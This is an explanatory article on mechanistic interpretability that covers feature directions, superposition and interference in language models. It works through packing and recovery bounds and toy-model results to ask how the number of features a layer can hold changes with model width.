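# How features and superposition change with model size in language models

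## What are features, circuits and superposition?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and predicts the next piece of text from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, want to know which properties those numbers represent, such as that a sentence is in French or mentions a dog. They call these properties features. Models seem to represent many more features than their lists have entries. The leading explanation is superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of possible lists and the directions overlap. The overlap lets a model represent more features, but it also makes the network hard to interpret, because measuring one feature picks up traces of others. It is still an open question whether this problem eases, persists or worsens as models grow.

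### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

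The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds back to the stream. The hidden units after the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons. After the last pair of layers, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

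Such a model can get bigger in several ways at once. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the sizes below for Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The total neurons column is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer.

| Model | Layers | Stream width | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total | Parameters |
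|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 86,016 | 0.60 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 6,144 | 172,032 | 1.72 billion |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 9,728 | 350,208 | 4.02 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 442,368 | 8.19 billion |

Between the top and bottom rows, the parameter count grows almost fourteenfold, but the stream is only four times wider and the stack is less than a third deeper. Parameters grow faster than width because a matrix between the stream and the neurons has one entry for each pair of stream dimension and neuron, so quadrupling both sides multiplies the entries by sixteen. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count also differs from the number used on each token, because these models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks at a time. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters and activates 22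 billion of them per token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A claim that superposition changes "with size" therefore has to specify whether size means width, depth, total parameters or active parameters.

### Features as directions

Let $h$ be the activation vector at some point in the network and $m$ its width, meaning the number of entries. The usual model of how $h$ encodes $d$ features is a weighted sum:

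$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its value on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work roughly like this. In its best-known illustration, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Only the final encoding has to be linear. For example, whether a passage is in French depends on its letters in a complicated way, but earlier layers can compute this before a later layer writes the answer along a direction. Linear encoding is convenient for the layers that follow because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if its weights line up with $w_i$.

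The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, leaves out whatever a network has discovered and humans have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. For a question about model size, a bigger problem is that this definition assumes that features get their own neurons once a network is large enough, which is part of what needs finding out. It is safer to define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input that a network represents internally, and to treat the direction as a model of how the network represents it.

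### Two features in a plane, then five

Some neurons have an obvious meaning and many do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, as a small example shows.

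In a layer with two neurons, every activation vector is a point in a plane. If the layer represents two features, the simplest arrangement puts each feature along the axis of one neuron, and a researcher can interpret the layer one neuron at a time. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, each feature changes the output of both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the layer still has no superposition, because it holds two features in two dimensions and their directions still meet at a right angle. Measuring $h$ along $w_1$ gives exactly $f_1$ whatever the value of $f_2$, and rotating back makes each neuron respond to a single feature again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses these two arrangements to show that mixed neurons can be an artefact of the axes.

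Then put five features in the same plane, with their directions spaced like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. Overlap is now unavoidable. If feature 1 alone is active, with value 1, measuring along the five spokes in order gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, where the true values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The discrepancies are interference. For directions of length one the general formula is

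$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

and the sum on the right is the interference on feature $i$.

A simple nonlinear step removes it here. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero (the ReLU function) leaves 0.69 for the right feature and 0 for the other four. This fails if features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, because their sum points exactly along spoke 2 and has length 0.62. That vector is identical to the one for feature 2 alone at value 0.62, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Five features fit in two dimensions only if such combinations are rare, which is why sparsity, the tendency of most features to be absent from most inputs, matters so much to the theory.

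### Overlap and recovery

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions. First, every feature must overlap with at least one other, meaning that the inner product of their directions is not zero. Second, some decoder, a function from $h$ back to the feature values, must recover each feature to a stated accuracy, measured by the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. The rotated pair fails the first condition because its directions do not overlap.

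This definition is a little broader than the common "more features than dimensions". Two features at 60 degrees in a plane satisfy it, even though a linear decoder can separate them perfectly. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for cases where no linear map can undo the mixing. The difference mostly disappears once $d$ exceeds $m$, because some directions then have to overlap.

The kind of decoder matters more. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads positive values of $h$ as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2, and it fails only when both features are present and cancel. If each feature appears on 1% of inputs, this decoder explains about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features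 are. So a poor score from a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression on the activations) doesn't show that the layer lacks the feature.

Interference can also be useful instead of adding noise. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions that help each other. For example, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Earlier toy models mostly used features that occur independently, unlike those in real text, so their regular geometry may be a poor guide to how a language model arranges its features.

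### From car detectors to toy models

A circuit is a set of units in a network, such as features or neurons, and the connections through which they carry out part of a computation. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects cars. A neuron in a middle layer has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so it fires when windows sit above wheels.

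Unexpectedly, the next layer had no pure car neuron of its own, and the weights instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons with little downside as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. Other researchers have since disputed this reading of the vision evidence. Elhage and colleagues trace the underlying idea to earlier work by Arora and others on word vectors, in which the vector of an ambiguous word looks like a sum of vectors for its separate meanings.

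The field lacked a case in which the true features were known until Elhage and colleagues built toy models in 2022. They generated artificial inputs with a known number of features, compressed them with a matrix $W$ into a narrower vector $h$, and trained the network to rebuild the inputs as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where $b$ is a learned offset. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon, like the spokes in the example above. These results showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language model contains. The paper calls it "very unclear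 what to generalize to real networks".

### What "more features" can mean

A claim that large models have more features may refer to different counts. One is the number of features that a layer represents, which can be smaller than the number in the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the length of a feature's vector to judge whether the feature is represented, so it excludes features whose vectors are near zero. A layer with $m$ dimensions can represent up to $m$ features at right angles to one another. Beyond $m$, features must overlap, and a layer may well overlap the features it keeps while dropping others.

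Another count is $k$, the number of features active at once. It can stay small while $d$ is enormous, since a sentence about tax law has no use for most of what a model knows about birds. Interference on a given input comes only from the features active on that input, so $k$ bears directly on how much crowding a layer can tolerate. (The trade-off between $d$, $m$ and $k$ has exact bounds, which need a treatment of their own.)

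The degree of sharing is the number of features per dimension, which is $d/m$ when the layer represents all $d$ features. This ratio can fall while the total number of features rises. Suppose a layer of width 1,000 represents 50,000 features and a layer of width 4,000 in a larger model represents 100,000. The larger model's layer has twice as many features but half as many per dimension. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter ratio that counts only features a given class of decoder can read back. In their example of two features in one dimension, the ratio is 2 for a ReLU decoder and 0 for a linear one at any reasonable accuracy. Two researchers can therefore get different ratios for the same layer because they used different decoders.

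### Stream, neurons and weights

Where in the network the sharing takes place also matters. In the residual stream, no individual entry is special. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would produce a model with identical outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask how many directions share the stream, but it is pointless to ask whether entry 512 has a clean meaning. In their example of a 50-layer transformer with four times as many neurons per layer as the stream has dimensions, the middle of the stream carries the outputs of a hundred times more neurons than it has dimensions.

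MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This singles out the neuron axes and encourages features to align with them during training, but does not guarantee that they will. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an MLP neuron is polysemantic, although the rotated pair shows that polysemanticity does not prove superposition.

Interference in the weights is the kind people most easily overlook. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. To find how strongly one feature influences another through the residual stream, a researcher multiplies the matrices along the path, which gives a "virtual weight" for that pair. Because everything passes through the same narrow vector, unrelated pairs also get sizeable virtual weights. *Characterizing interference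 weights in a tiny language model* gives a clear example from a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 256. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does affect the model's prediction, but only ever makes it worse. Other paths in the model normally outweigh it.

A result about one site in a model is weak evidence about the others. If every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B stood for exactly one feature, and no two neurons shared a feature, each layer would still have 12,288 neurons writing into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions could not all be at right angles. Features would still overlap in the stream and in the weights that pass through it, even though they did not overlap in the neurons.

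### Why the effect of size matters

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open how superposition changes with model size. It might go away with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase. Much of their interest came from safety. They wanted to list every feature in a model, because checking a claim such as "no feature for deception takes part in this circuit" requires a list that leaves no features out.

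The number of features a researcher has to find depends on how the ratio of features to dimensions changes with model size. If large models gave each feature its own neuron, a researcher could in principle go through the neurons one by one. If the ratio holds steady, the number of features grows in proportion to width, and methods that work on a small model should carry over with a predictable increase in work. If the ratio climbs, the number of features grows faster than the model, and a method that finds most of the features in a small model could miss most of them in a large one. Circuits are harder still to catalog, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. In 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly were extracting tens of millions of features from Anthropic's models and worried that they would eventually need billions. Even ten million features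 make a hundred trillion pairs, each with a virtual weight that may not be meaningful.

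## How many features can a layer of a given width hold?

With unlimited precision, a layer of width 1 could hold any number of features. If each feature is either present or absent, one real number can record them all in its binary digits, one digit per feature. But the next layer could make almost no use of this record, because a neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum can't isolate a single digit. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on what kind of decoder has to recover them, how accurately, and on which inputs.

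### Two features in one dimension

Take again the two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The ReLU decoder misses both features when they coincide, which happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, so the mean squared error on each feature is $p^2$. The variance of a feature is $p(1-p)$, and the share of it that the decoder recovers is

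$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That is 89% for features present on a tenth of inputs, and it approaches 100% as they get rarer.

A linear decoder can only rescale $h$ and add a constant, so its best score is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Features 1 and 2 contribute equal variance to $h$, so this squared correlation is exactly one half. Making the features sparser doesn't raise the score, because feature 2 interferes less often but feature 1 also appears less often, and the ratio of signal to interference stays the same.

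Above $p = 1/3$, the ReLU decoder scores below one half and is no longer the better one. Sharing the dimension also has to beat storing feature 1 perfectly and always guessing that feature 2 is absent. Shi and colleagues calculate that the total squared error is $2p^2$ with sharing and $p$ without, so sharing gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

### Three features in a plane

A plane can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU removes the negative readings, so recovery is exact at any strength. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder identifies the right pair but recovers each value at half strength. If all three are active with equal values, the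 directions cancel and $h = 0$. An input with no active features also gives $h = 0$, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

The same thing happens whenever $d$ exceeds $m$. Some nonzero combination of feature values then adds up to zero in $h$, so adding it to any input leaves $h$ unchanged. In the plane that combination is $(1, 1, 1)$, so $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 1)$ also give the same $h$. Sparsity helps because it can rule out such pairs. If every combination that adds up to zero involves more than $2k$ features, two different inputs with at most $k$ active features each can't give the same $h$, because they differ in at most $2k$ features.

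### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, limits how well any arrangement can keep its directions apart. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them (ignoring sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

To see why, write all the inner products in a $d \times d$ table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when these $m$ eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least $d^2/m$. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes $d$, so the other $d(d-1)$ squared entries add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. The largest of them is at least their average, which is at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$.

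For 100,000 features, raising the width from 1,000 to 4,000 lowers the Welch bound from about 0.031 to 0.015. When the number of features $d$ is much larger than the width $m$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times the width. At a width of 4,000, going from 100,000 features to ten million raises the bound only to 0.016. The Welch bound therefore doesn't usefully limit the number of features.

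The bound is also a best case that a set of directions may not reach. The three directions in a plane reach it exactly, at 1/2, but the pentagon from the previous section has a worst overlap of 0.81, compared with a bound of 0.61. With 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is almost as low as possible, but the worst pair overlaps by about 0.2.

### Why so many directions fit

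In high dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Their inner product is a sum of many small terms with random signs, and most of it cancels. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this into a count. If every entry of every direction is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair does so is below $d^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is less than 1, some arrangement has no bad pair, which guarantees room for about

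$$d = e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

directions. With overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula gives 22,000 directions at width 1,000, 485 million at width 2,000 and more than $10^{17}$ at width 4,000. Doubling the width squares the number.

The number of directions grows exponentially with width only if the tolerance for overlap is fixed. If overlaps must stay below 0.1, the formula guarantees only 12 directions at width 1,000, even though 1,000 perpendicular directions fit.

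The count is also about pairs of directions, but a layer has to store sums of them. If an absent feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of five active ones, all with the same sign, the overlaps add up to a reading of 1, as if the feature were fully present. A guarantee about reading features therefore has to account for $k$, the number active at once.

### Reading every combination with one linear map

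Garg and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often conflate. Linear representation means that $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value can be recovered by a fixed weighted sum of the entries of $h$. They ask how wide a layer must be to have both properties. Each recovered value must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every input with at most $k$ active features, where each feature's value is between −1 and 1.

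A width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ when $k$ features are active. The error is at most $k$ times the largest overlap, so keeping all overlaps below $\varepsilon/k$ is sufficient. Putting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ into the packing formula gives a width of about $4k^2 \ln d / \varepsilon^2$. The width grows with the square of $k$ because the formula divides by $\mu^2$, so ten times as many active features require overlaps ten times smaller and a hundred times the width.

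A cleverer design can't do much better, because Garg and colleagues also prove that a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{d}{k}$ is necessary. Let $M_{ij}$ be the response of feature $i$'s readout to feature $j$. The matrix $M$ has rank at most $m$ and entries close to 1 on its diagonal. Noga Alon proved that such a matrix must have high rank if all its off-diagonal entries are small. So if $m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem then implies that at least one readout responds that strongly to $2k$ or more other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features together changes the readout by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof needs $k$ to be small compared with $d$, and Garg and colleagues are interested in $k$ no larger than the order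 of $\log d$.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not change this limit. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the weighted sum alone also separates them. The ReLU helped with two features in one dimension because the score was an average over inputs in which the features rarely occurred together. This limit applies to readouts that must work for every combination of $k$ features, however rare.

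The features' own directions need not be close to perpendicular, as long as each feature's readout overlaps little with the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every feature's direction, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, but the readings stay accurate. Measuring the angles between feature directions in a trained model therefore doesn't determine how much the features interfere, unless the vectors all have similar, modest lengths. Separate readouts don't avoid the Welch bound, though. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) derives the same floor for any linear readout, once each reading is scaled to give a feature's own value correctly.

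### Reading most combinations

A guarantee for every combination may be stricter than a language model needs. If the directions are random, the contributions of $k$ active features have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping it small takes a width proportional to $k$ instead of $k^2$. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this precise. For any one set of $k$ active features and no other noise, all the readings are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

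$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

This result is compatible with the one from Garg and colleagues, because a layer can read almost all combinations correctly and still fail on a few of the huge number that exist. But the probability in Vompa's formula comes partly from drawing the directions at random. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so the same combinations fail every time, and the harm depends on how often those combinations appear in text.

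### Recovery by sparse optimisation

A decoder can do better if it uses the fact that few features are active. This is the idea behind compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing signals from few measurements. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a simple linear program can reconstruct the signal. Of all the feature values that would produce the observed $h$, the program picks those with the smallest total absolute value.

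*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) explains geometrically why this works. The vectors whose total absolute value is at most some constant form a many-sided solid, and the sparse ones lie at its sharp corners and edges. The candidates that fit $h$ form a flat surface through the true answer. If that answer is at a sharp corner and the surface has a random orientation, the surface usually misses the rest of the solid, so the true answer has a smaller total absolute value than any other candidate. The paper's bound for a $k$-sparse vector is about $2k\ln(d/k) + 5k/4$ random measurements. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* (Rudelson) gives a larger figure, $11.7k\,(1.5 + \ln(d/k))$, that covers all $k$-sparse inputs at once.

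The table gives the width each formula requires when $d$ is 100,000. For the linear maps, readings may be off by up to 0.5, which is the limit for telling a feature with value 1 from an absent one. "One combination" means a given set of active features, for which the linear map has a 99% chance of success. Sparse optimisation recovers the values exactly.

| Decoder and guarantee | Width for k = 10 | Width for k = 100 |
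|---|---|---|
| One linear map, all combinations | 18,400 | 1,840,000 |
| One linear map, one combination | 1,340 | 13,400 |
| Sparse optimisation, all combinations | 1,250 | 9,800 |
| Sparse optimisation, one combination | 200 | 1,500 |

These widths are sufficient, and smaller ones may work. The largest is useless, since 100,000 dimensions would already give every feature its own.

*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that any decoder, including sparse optimisation, needs a width of at least order $k\log(d/k)$ if it must also tolerate a little stray activity in the other features. For a fixed encoder, the proof takes a large collection of $k$-sparse patterns that all differ substantially and surrounds each with a small ball of tolerable disturbances. The images of these balls in $m$ dimensions must not overlap, or the decoder would confuse two patterns.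 They must also all fit inside one larger ball, whose volume exceeds each image's volume by a constant factor raised to the power $m$. The logarithm of the number of patterns is of order $k\log(d/k)$, so $m$ must be at least of that order.

These widths apply to a transformer only if two conditions hold. First, the encoder must have the right geometry, for instance by roughly preserving the length of every sparse vector. Random matrices do this at sufficient width, but a trained encoder may not. Second, the network must carry out the optimisation, which takes many steps, whereas a neuron computes only one weighted sum and one nonlinearity. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding of this kind, so later layers could in principle recover features that a linear probe misses, but that possibility doesn't mean trained models do so.

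### Sharing out the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature takes up. Let $G_{ij}$ be the inner product of the directions of features $i$ and $j$. The capacity of feature $i$ is then

$$C_i = \frac{G_{ii}^2}{G_{i1}^2 + G_{i2}^2 + \dots + G_{id}^2},$$

where the denominator includes $G_{ii}^2$ as one of its terms. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. Each of the two opposite features in one dimension has a capacity of 1/2, each of the three in a plane has 2/3, and each in the pentagon has 2/5.

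In all three cases the capacities add up to the width, which is the largest total possible. The rows of the table of inner products all lie in a space of at most $m$ dimensions, and $C_i$ is the squared cosine of the angle between row $i$ and the $i$-th coordinate axis. That can't exceed the squared length of the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the space, and these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the space. So if 100,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, their average capacity is at most 0.01. Scherlis and colleagues use capacity to study which features training favours, which a later section covers.

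For uncorrelated features with equal variance, $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and the reading along its direction. An average capacity of 0.01 therefore means that these readings explain about 1% of the variance. Even so, the layer may identify the active features almost without error. Suppose that ten features chosen at random are active on each input, all with value 1, and that the directions are random. The interference on any reading then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$. A threshold at 0.5 is five standard deviations away, so even with 100,000 features to check, an inactive feature crosses it on about 3 inputs in 100. The explained variance is low because each feature is absent from 99.99% of inputs and so barely varies, while small interference is present on every input.

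### Limited precision

Storing features in the digits of one number fails in practice because activations have limited precision. If each entry of $h$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, and values closer together than $r$ are indistinguishable, then $h$ has at most $(1 + 2R/r)^m$ distinguishable states. With 16 bits per entry, a layer of width 1,000 carries at most 16,000 bits. If 100,000 features each switch on and off like a fair coin, representing them takes 100,000 bits, but if they are sparse, with only 100 active at once, specifying which ones are active takes only about 1,140 bits.

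The same accounting lets Do Ba and colleagues extend their lower bound to encoders drawn at random. They pack a long message into the input so that any successful decoder could recover it. Each entry of $h$ carries only a limited number of bits, so the layer needs enough entries to carry the whole message.

### What doubling the width buys

The formulas above give the following effects when the width doubles. The middle column holds $k$ fixed and the last column holds $d$ fixed. In the row for limited precision, the layer only has to record which features are active.

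| Criterion | Total features $d$ | Active features $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own dimension | Doubles | No limit |
| Average capacity stays the same | Doubles | No limit |
| All pairwise overlaps stay below a fixed value | Squares | Not covered |
| One linear map reads all combinations | Squares | Rises by about 40% |
| One linear map reads most combinations | At least squares | Doubles |
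| Sparse optimisation recovers the values | $d/k$ at least squares | Slightly more than doubles |
| Limited precision | $d/k$ at least squares | Slightly more than doubles |

Doubling the width also lowers the Welch bound by about 29%.

Solving one of these formulas for $d$ using a real model's width gives an almost meaningless answer, because $d$ appears inside a logarithm and small changes in the other quantities alter it enormously. Take Vompa's formula with a width of 4,096, as in Qwen3-8B, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The formula guarantees room for 650 million features if 20 are active at once, 130,000 if 30 are active, and fewer than the layer's 4,096 dimensions if 40 are active. To get a useful estimate, a researcher would need to know the number of active features, $k$, very accurately, along with how much error the later layers tolerate.

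Real directions are not random either. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, 16 from the MLP layers of a language model and 24 from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. For each matrix, they calculated the lowest mean squared interference a linear readout could achieve and compared it with the theoretical floor. Random matrices of the same shapes came within 0.05% of the floor, while the released ones were between 0.6% and 20% above it. In the released matrices, at least one feature also became impossible to read reliably with 4 to 40 fewer features active than in a random matrix of the same shape. The excess interference seems to come from what the models learned, since sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7% of the floor. Being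 close to the floor therefore doesn't show that a code is efficient, and a guarantee for random directions may not hold for trained ones.

Correlations between features can allow a layer to hold more of them. Prieto and colleagues point out that if the values of $d$ features always vary within an $m$-dimensional subspace, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly, however large $d$ is. The interference on each feature is then proportional to the feature itself. Text meets this condition only approximately, but limits derived for independent features still need not apply to a language model. Even a correct limit on storage would not determine how many features a trained layer stores or how many the next layer can use. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing $d$ new features can require at least about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons,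 even though storing them may take only about $\log d$.

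## What does training do with extra width, and does that explain scaling laws?

Training lowers a loss, so a layer keeps a feature only if dropping it would raise the loss more than the interference it causes. Toy models, where this trade-off can be calculated exactly, show that extra width can make room for missing features or reduce interference among those already there. Which of these happens in language models matters for explaining scaling laws, the empirical rules by which a model's prediction loss falls as a power of its size. Some researchers argue that interference explains a large part of the fall.

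### Dropping a feature, sharing a dimension or taking a whole one

The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues compresses $d$ feature values into $m$ numbers and rebuilds them through a ReLU. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i I_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big],$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the rebuilt value of feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance, a weight that the experimenter chooses. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

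Without the ReLU, training gives each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, because an extra feature always adds at least as much interference as benefit. The ReLU changes this tradeoff most when features are sparse. When only one feature is active, the ReLU and a slightly negative offset can remove the interference, as in the earlier example of five features in a plane. The remaining error comes largely from inputs with several active features, and as features get sparser, these inputs become rare much faster than the features do.

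The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often the features appear, and trained ten models at each setting. The layer can keep feature 1, keep feature 2, or store both in opposite directions. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is present and $I$ the importance of the second. If the layer drops feature 2, its best guess is the average value, which costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If the features share the dimension, errors arise only when both are present. Each rebuilt value is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing therefore beats dropping feature 2 when

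$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

Two equally important features share one dimension if each is present on fewer than 57% of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, they share only below 16%, and above that the layer drops the second feature. The best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss curves cross, and the trained models showed similarly sharp boundaries. With three features in two dimensions, an extra feature that is important enough gets its own dimension, and the other two share the remaining one.

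These boundaries depend on the details, and the formula above compares only the obvious candidates. Shi and colleagues point to an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, who found another candidate for a version without offsets. When both features are important and often present, their directions can line up, so the layer stores something like their sum.

Scherlis and colleagues found a more general rule in a different toy model, one with quadratic activations. In that model, how much of a dimension a feature gets depends on its kurtosis, which is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance can get a fraction of a dimension. When it is below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing in the cases they analysed. A feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$,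 and zero otherwise, has kurtosis $1/p$, so sharing becomes possible when the feature is present on less than a third of inputs.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at simple fractions. These included the values already given for opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and 3/4 for tetrahedra. They also found that doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, as long as there were far more features than dimensions. The number of features per dimension therefore stayed constant, which can't continue once the model has learned every feature in the data.

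### From some features to all of them

*Emergent phases of superposition* follows the same toy autoencoder past that point. Its main example has 10,000 equally important features. An average input has 50 active features, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. At small widths, the trained feature vectors fall into two groups, one with lengths near zero and one with lengths of order one. The features are statistically identical, so nothing in the data determines which ones end up in the second group. As the width grows, the second group expands until it includes every feature. The fraction of features represented reaches 1 without a jump, which physicists call a continuous phase transition.

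The layer is in superposition both before and after the transition, representing more features than it has dimensions. At the transition, it stops leaving features out.

The width at which this happens follows from comparing two costs. A dropped feature costs its mean squared value. It is present with probability $k/d$, and its mean square when present is 4/3, so the cost is

$$\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{k}{d},$$

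whatever the width.

A represented feature suffers interference from about $k$ active features. Trained directions have squared overlaps close to the Welch bound, about $1/m$ on average, so the interference has a variance of about $4k/3m$. On a typical input, absent features outnumber present ones by about $d/k$ to one. To keep noise on all those absent features from leaking through the ReLU, the offset has to cut off readings below roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(d/k)}$ standard deviations. But the offset also lowers the readings of features that are present. Longer feature vectors scale these readings back up, though no single scaling factor can undo a subtraction for weak and strong values alike. With values spread between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared shift remains. Multiplying this by the probability that the feature is present gives

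$$\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2\ln\frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{4k}{3m} = \frac{2k^2}{3dm}\ln\frac{d}{k}.$$

The two costs are equal at $m = \tfrac12 k\ln(d/k)$, which is 132 in the example. That isn't yet the critical width, because a newly represented feature also interferes with all the others. Total interference grows with the square of the number of features represented, so adding the last feature costs twice its own share. The critical width is therefore

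$$m^* = k \ln\frac{d}{k} = 50 \times \ln 200 \approx 265.$$

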